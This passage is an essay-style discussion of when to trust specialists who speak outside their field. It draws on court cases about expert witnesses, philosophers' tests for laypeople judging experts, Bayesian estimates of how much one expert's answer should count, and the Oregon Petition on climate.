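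English civil courts have sometimes preferred a specialist from a neighbouring field. The Academy of Experts' *Novartis Grimsby Ltd v John Cookson* describes the case of a man who blamed his bladder cancer on chemicals at work, although smoking was another possible cause. The trial judge preferred the evidence of a urologist, a surgeon who treats the bladder, to that of an epidemiologist. The company appealed, arguing that only the epidemiologist could properly compare the two risks and that the urologist had gone beyond his expertise as a clinician. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in 2007.

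The company's objection was serious. A urologist knows the disease well but mostly sees people who already have something wrong with them. Comparing the two causes requires knowing how often smokers, chemical workers and other people get the cancer. A urologist can learn this from published studies, so the fair test is whether this urologist had done so, which his job title doesn't show.

### How well do judges police the boundary?

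There is good evidence that American judges have often misapplied Rule 702. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment concluded that many courts had left the reliability requirements to the jury, when the judge should have decided them first. The committee's reporter describes six years of work on the change in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Lawyers for Civil Justice had made the same complaint to the committee in *Why Loudermill Speaks Louder Than the Rule* (2020), citing a 2011 ruling that the factual basis of an opinion generally affects its credibility, not whether the jury may hear it. The group campaigns for corporate defendants, who benefit when judges exclude more opposing experts, but the committee reached much the same conclusion.

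These complaints are about reliability in general. They don't show how often judges let experts testify outside their field, or how often judges exclude someone who would have been right. Judges' legal training may not help them much here, since Dan Kahan's study found that their impartiality on legal questions did not extend to disputes outside the law.

Judges also depend on lawyers to notice the problem. In Clark's case, the Court of Appeal said in 2003 that if the defence had challenged the statistic at trial, the wisest course would have been to exclude it. The Academy of Experts' *When the expert becomes part of the problem* describes something similar in a Northern Ireland murder case. A prosecution psychiatrist first suggested in the witness box that the defendant's motive was "spousal revenge", after prosecution lawyers had given him research on the subject. His report also quoted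 her as saying "he destroyed my life, so I destroyed his", but his handwritten notes had only the first half of the sentence.

In 2025 the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal quashed her convictions and criticised the psychiatrist, the prosecution and the trial judge. The court thought the problems might have gone undiscovered if the defence lawyers had not persisted in getting the psychiatrist's notes. Checking whether he was testifying within his field would not have revealed them either, because a defendant's mental state is well within psychiatry.

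England and Wales tightened their rules in the same year. New Criminal Procedure Rules, which mainly combine the 2020 rules with nine sets of amendments, came into force in October 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) followed in November. Experts must now disclose past disciplinary proceedings and criticism by a professional body or regulator, even if the matter has since been resolved. They must also disclose relevant official warnings, such as one about a method they used. These changes should help courts to spot experts who have been disciplined or criticised before, but an eminent doctor who misuses a statistic for the first time would have nothing to disclose.

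Some critics want compulsory training and registration for expert witnesses. The Academy of Experts, which trains and accredits them, supports training but opposes further regulation because it might exclude the people with the most relevant experience. Registration would also create another credential, which could show that a paediatrician understood the duties of a witness, but the court would still have to notice when a question needed a statistician.

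## How much weight should a listener give to a specialist from another field?

Judges can exclude expert witnesses and lawyers can cross-examine them, but someone who hears a physicist talk about vaccines on the radio has to decide alone how much to believe. Philosophers have proposed tests that might help, and basic probability theory gives a rough idea of how much one person's answer should count.

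### Tests a layperson could use

The best-known list of tests comes from Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge the subject itself, so Goldman looks for evidence about the experts. He considers five sources:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
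- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

Listeners have trouble judging specialists by their arguments because most steps in a technical argument are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only people in the field can check them. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. But Goldman admits that a polished debater can give the same impression without the knowledge. *Intellectual virtue signaling and nonexpert credibility* goes further, arguing that non-experts often outdo real experts at displaying intellectual virtue. A physicist used to public speaking could therefore seem more thoughtful about vaccines than an immunologist without that experience.

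Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap could arise because companies sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to make a sponsor's name worth knowing.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. Novices rarely have a record to look at, but astronomers with good records can train other people and vouch for them. A degree can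 therefore give novices a reason to trust newcomers who have no record yet.

A degree is weaker evidence of expertise outside its field. Astronomers who award doctorates have shown that they can predict eclipses, and they check whether the student has learned their methods. Neither their success nor their approval is evidence that the student understands vaccines.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more exact about where outsiders rank. She orders speakers on a scientific question from least to most expert, using information anyone can find online. The examples in the table concern whether a vaccine causes a side effect.

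| Level | Who belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laypeople | A shopkeeper |
| 2 | People with a first degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science | An engineer |
| 3 | Scientists with a PhD in another field | A particle physicist |
| 4 | Scientists with a PhD in another field and a relevant skill | A statistician checking how a trial used statistics |
| 5 | Scientists with a PhD in the field | An immunologist who left research for publishing |
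| 6 | Scientists who regularly publish research in the field | An immunologist at a university |
| 7 | Scientists whose current work other specialists build on | An immunologist whom others often cite |
| 8 | Leaders of the field | An immunologist whose methods became standard |

Anderson thinks a listener should give each level more weight than the one below it, with especially steep increases at the top three. On highly technical subjects such as climate science, she thinks people at levels 2 and 3 have little expertise. Her ranking therefore gives a doctorate in another field some weight, but not much.

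Anderson's ranking broadly fits Harry Collins's test on gravitational waves, in which astronomers and astrophysicists scored far below the specialists and only just above social scientists. But Collins nearly matched the specialists, and he would be at level 1 because he has no physics degree. The ranking relies on degrees and publications, so it misses people who learned a subject in some other way. Anderson accepts that laypeople often have local knowledge relevant to a scientific question, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did, but she gives such people no separate place in the ranking.

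A person's level also depends on the exact question. Roy Meadow ranked high on the illnesses of babies, but only at level 2 on whether two risks could be multiplied together, because there he was a physician talking about statistics. The jury heard both answers from the same witness and had no reason to think that his level had changed.

### Can a layperson apply the tests?

Neil Levy thinks philosophers expect too much of such tests. He argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that applying them well to a lasting dispute takes the expertise the listener lacks.

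Agreement among experts means little if they all copied one person, so the listener has to know how independently they reached their views. But scientists have to rely on one another, and the right amount of reliance may differ between linguistics and the study of glaciers. Only someone who knows a field well can tell when scientists there rely on one another too much. Credentials don't settle lasting disputes, because both sides usually have them. Climate sceptics had Frederick Seitz, and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines have Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Each side also accuses the other of having a financial interest, and climate scientists face this accusation because they depend on grants.

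On Levy's view, it is hard even to tell whether a speaker has left their field, because a listener has to judge where one field ends and another begins, and which skills carry over between them.

Levy concludes that people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust their experts. Someone who trusts different institutions will check credentials just as carefully and end up believing different people. Neither can use the tests to find out which institutions deserved trust. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, but he thinks it is correct.

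A dispute from 2021 supports him. The committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for all healthy 12-to-15-year-olds, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them for that age group. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025) applies Goldman's five tests and finds them of little use to a parent faced with this disagreement. The two groups may not have differed much in credentials or track record, and parents couldn't have judged the arguments without learning a lot of statistics.

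But both groups were specialists. Tests that can't distinguish between two vaccine experts may still distinguish a vaccine expert from a physicist, which is easier.

In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann suggests that laypeople can start by treating someone as an expert, at least in a minimal sense, if science has selected that person through training and open competition. They can then follow the view most of these experts share. They should stop if they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Grundmann trusts agreement more than eminence because eminent people can go wrong late in their careers. He gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who came to deny that a virus causes AIDS.

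Levy could fairly reply that this method takes trust in science for granted. But a listener who is impressed by a physicist's doctorate already trusts universities to recognise competence, and the same universities award doctorates in immunology. If a university's approval is a reason to listen to the physicist about vaccines, it is a better reason to listen to immunologists, because the university examined their knowledge of the subject. This is the best reply to Levy on the narrow question of outsiders. The listener only needs to find out what each doctorate was in, and the argument works even if the tests only extend trust.

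The reply doesn't work for a listener who trusts universities in general but thinks immunology has gone wrong. That listener needs evidence that doesn't come from immunologists, such as a track record anyone can see. Levy doubts that such a record often helps, because a dispute it could settle would usually have ended by now.

Levy accepts that reminders to check someone's credentials or funding are sometimes useful. In *Knowledge about skepticism*, a response to critics, he says that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts and be justified in holding it. He doubts only whether that knowledge rests on the tests. A listener can therefore use the tests, but shouldn't expect them to persuade someone who trusts different institutions.

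### When an argument makes credentials irrelevant

A listener who can follow the physicist's reasoning may not need the credentials. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that a good argument "screens off" the authority of the person who gives it. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that good arguments exist. Someone who already has the arguments learns little more from the belief:

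P(claim is true | argument, expert believes it) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that sometimes runs at night and makes the path slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night has some reason to walk carefully. Once they know the sprinkler is on, they learn nothing more about the path from the time of day.

The equation holds only if the listener can assess the argument. Otherwise the technical words may impress them, but they are still relying on the speaker's authority. Yudkowsky gives authority a little weight even when the argument is clear, because an expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side and because some steps depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire.

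The argument is strongest in Sally Clark's case. A reader doesn't need medical training to see why Meadow was wrong to square the risk of one death to calculate the risk of two, and anyone who saw the error could disregard his eminence on that point.

Pauling's comparison of Cameron's patients with other patients was just as easy to follow. Readers could check every step Pauling gave them, but few would have asked how the doctors chose the date from which they counted survival. A specialist in cancer trials would have been much more likely to ask. When a speaker comes from another field, both the speaker and the listener may miss what the argument leaves out. The listener can reduce this risk by finding out whether specialists have already answered the argument.

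### How much one answer should count

If the listener can't assess the argument, the speaker's answer is the only evidence left, and its weight depends on how often such speakers are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this ratio:

(chance that the speaker gives this answer if it is correct) / (chance that the speaker gives it if it is wrong)

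Take a question with four options and a speaker who picks the correct one with probability *a*. The top of the ratio is then *a*. The speaker picks some wrong option with probability 1 − *a*, and if the mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options, each gets (1 − *a*)/3. The speaker's answer therefore multiplies the odds by

*a* / ((1 − *a*)/3)

Suppose specialists get 65% of such questions right and people with doctorates in other fields get 34%. When a specialist picks an answer, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by 0.65/0.117, or about 5.6. When an outsider picks it, they are multiplied by 0.34/0.22, or about 1.5. A random guess is right 25% of the time and multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

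| Listener's starting confidence in the option | After a specialist picks it | After an outsider picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 15% |
| 25% | 65% | 34% |
| 50% | 85% | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

At these accuracies, the outsider's answer is useful but rarely changes what a listener should do. It would take four outsiders, independently reaching the same answer, to slightly outweigh one specialist.

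The calculation assumes, among other things, that an average accuracy applies to one particular question, but a physicist may have studied that question closely or not at all. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) similarly distinguishes a person's expertise from their authority on a single question, which depends on how well-founded their belief about it is.

Outsiders' mistakes may also cluster on one tempting answer. If outsiders pick that answer equally often whether or not it is correct, their choice is no evidence for it. This is a serious worry for outsiders especially, because specialists in the field are the most likely to have learned why a tempting answer is wrong.

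The calculation also assumes that the listener would have heard from this speaker regardless of the speaker's opinion. If a producer keeps calling people with doctorates until one agrees to say that a vaccine is dangerous, the listener learns only that at least one person with a doctorate was willing to say so.

Some philosophers would not weigh a specialist's answer in this way. According to Grundmann, a layperson who recognises a real expert should set their own reasons aside, because the expert has more evidence and reasons better from it. Even if this is right, it does not justify the same deference to specialists outside their field, since a physicist may have no more evidence about vaccines than the listener does.

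### When the outsider contradicts the specialists

Suppose a specialist picks option A, the outsider picks B, and the listener had no opinion beforehand. The chance that both speakers would answer in this way is:

- 0.65 × 0.22 = 0.143 if A is correct
- 0.117 × 0.34 = 0.040 if B is correct
- 0.117 × 0.22 = 0.026 if C is correct, and the same if D is.

These add up to 0.234, so the chance that A is correct is 0.143/0.234, or 61%. The table also gives the result for three specialists who reach the same answer independently.

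| What the listener has heard | Chance that A is correct | Chance that B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist says A | 65% | 12% |
| One specialist says A, and an outsider says B | 61% | 17% |
| Three specialists say A | 98.3% | 0.6% |
| Three specialists say A, and an outsider says B | 98.0% | 0.9% |

The outsider is right 34% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when contradicting one specialist and less than 1% of the time when contradicting three. Most of the outsider's correct answers are on questions the specialists also get right. Listeners therefore give the outsider too much weight if they don't reduce it when the outsider contradicts specialists.

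The last two rows depend on the three specialists being independent. Goldman gives a formula for what a second expert adds to a first. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they were more likely to disagree when the first expert was wrong than when the first was right. A guru's devoted follower agrees either way, so their agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 80% of the time, as long as that percentage is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. The second expert's agreement could add evidence if they ran their own experiment or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons. A physicist who says that a vaccine is safe because immunologists say so is probably right, but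 a listener who has already heard from the immunologists learns nothing new.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose carefully whom to follow may be an exception, because their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, even though they never check the leader's claims.

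People who reject a consensus often accuse the specialists of groupthink. This is a good line of attack because, under the formula, a thousand specialists might count as only a few if the accusation is right. Levy is probably correct that a layperson can't judge whether it is. But even if the listener counts all the specialists as one, as in the second row of the table, their answer is still more than three times as likely to be right as the outsider's. To justify preferring the outsider's answer, the critic would have to show that the specialists are no more accurate about their own subject than people who have never studied it.

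### Counting signatures on the Oregon Petition

In 1998, Frederick Seitz urged American scientists to sign a petition against the Kyoto Protocol that became famous as the Oregon Petition. By 2008, its organisers claimed 31,072 signers. Anderson uses the petition to show how much a layperson can discover in a few minutes on Wikipedia.

Only 3,697 of the signers, or 12%, claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and only 1,400 claimed a PhD in a subject related to climate. Nobody knew how many had published climate research. *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a PhD in climate science and found one active researcher. Six people said they would not sign the petition again, and eight said they had signed after an informal look at the evidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that even among the 1,400, few would reach level 6 in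 Anderson's ranking. Most of the other signers would be at level 2 or 3.

The total also leaves out how many people could have signed but did not. In the four-option example, outsiders choose any particular wrong answer 22% of the time. At that rate, about 141,000 outsiders would include 31,072 who sincerely believed the same mistake. The United States has millions of people with science degrees, so a petition for a false claim could easily collect this many honest signatures.

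The petition's roughly 31,000 signers would be 31% of the recipients if 100,000 people had received it, but only about 1% if 3 million had. Even if we knew how many people received it, the percentage would be hard to interpret, because some people never sign petitions and others throw away the letter. A survey is more informative because it asks a defined group and counts the answers on both sides. The surveys Anderson cites found that about 97% of the most active climate researchers accept that humans are warming the planet.

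The signers also did not reach their views independently. If ten outsiders, each 34% accurate, reached the same answer independently, their agreement would multiply the odds that it was right by about 78. But if the imitation journal article that came with Seitz's letter persuaded most of the signers, their signatures add little evidence beyond the article itself.

The objection that a petition doesn't show how many specialists declined to sign also applies to petitions for better causes, such as the one 400 historians signed opposing President Clinton's impeachment.

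### Questions to ask, in order

A listener can turn these points into a series of questions. The easiest come first, and the first two will often be enough.

1. What field does this question belong to, and what did the speaker train and work in? A doctorate is evidence of competence in what its examiners checked. If the speaker comes from another field but the claim is about a method they know well, as when a statistician criticises a trial's statistics, they deserve more weight on that part of the question and no more on the rest.

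2. What do most specialists think? If they agree with the speaker, the listener can rely on them, and the speaker adds little. If they disagree, the arithmetic favours them heavily. If they are divided, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement, and one outsider's opinion is usually too weak to change that.

3. Why is this person the one speaking? An opinion counts for less if a producer, a company or the organiser of a petition went looking for it. The listener should also ask who pays the speaker, since that is one of the easier things to find out.

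4. Does the speaker describe the specialists' view fairly and respond to their objections? A speaker who does so shows some of the sense of when to defer that Levy and Varley look for in outsiders. Anderson gives the example of someone who says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to whales, and the person simply repeats the claim. A listener can see that this is no answer without knowing anything about fossils. Failing this test should count for more than passing it, because a skilful debater can pass it and still be wrong.

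5. Can the listener check the argument, or find a specialist with no stake in the answer who will? An argument that survives this can outweigh anyone's credentials, including those of the specialists. This is the outsider's best chance of deserving to be believed against them.

6. Has the speaker made predictions about this subject that anyone can check? Few speakers have, which is why the question comes so late. When the claim is a forecast, though, it should move up the list, since a doctorate made almost no difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study.

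7. Would the listener have answered all these questions in the same way if the speaker had reached the opposite conclusion? People tend to trust experts who share their politics, as Güngör and colleagues found, and they may check the credentials only of those who don't. A listener who looked up the physicist's degree only after disliking what the physicist said should now look up the degrees of the people they agreed with.
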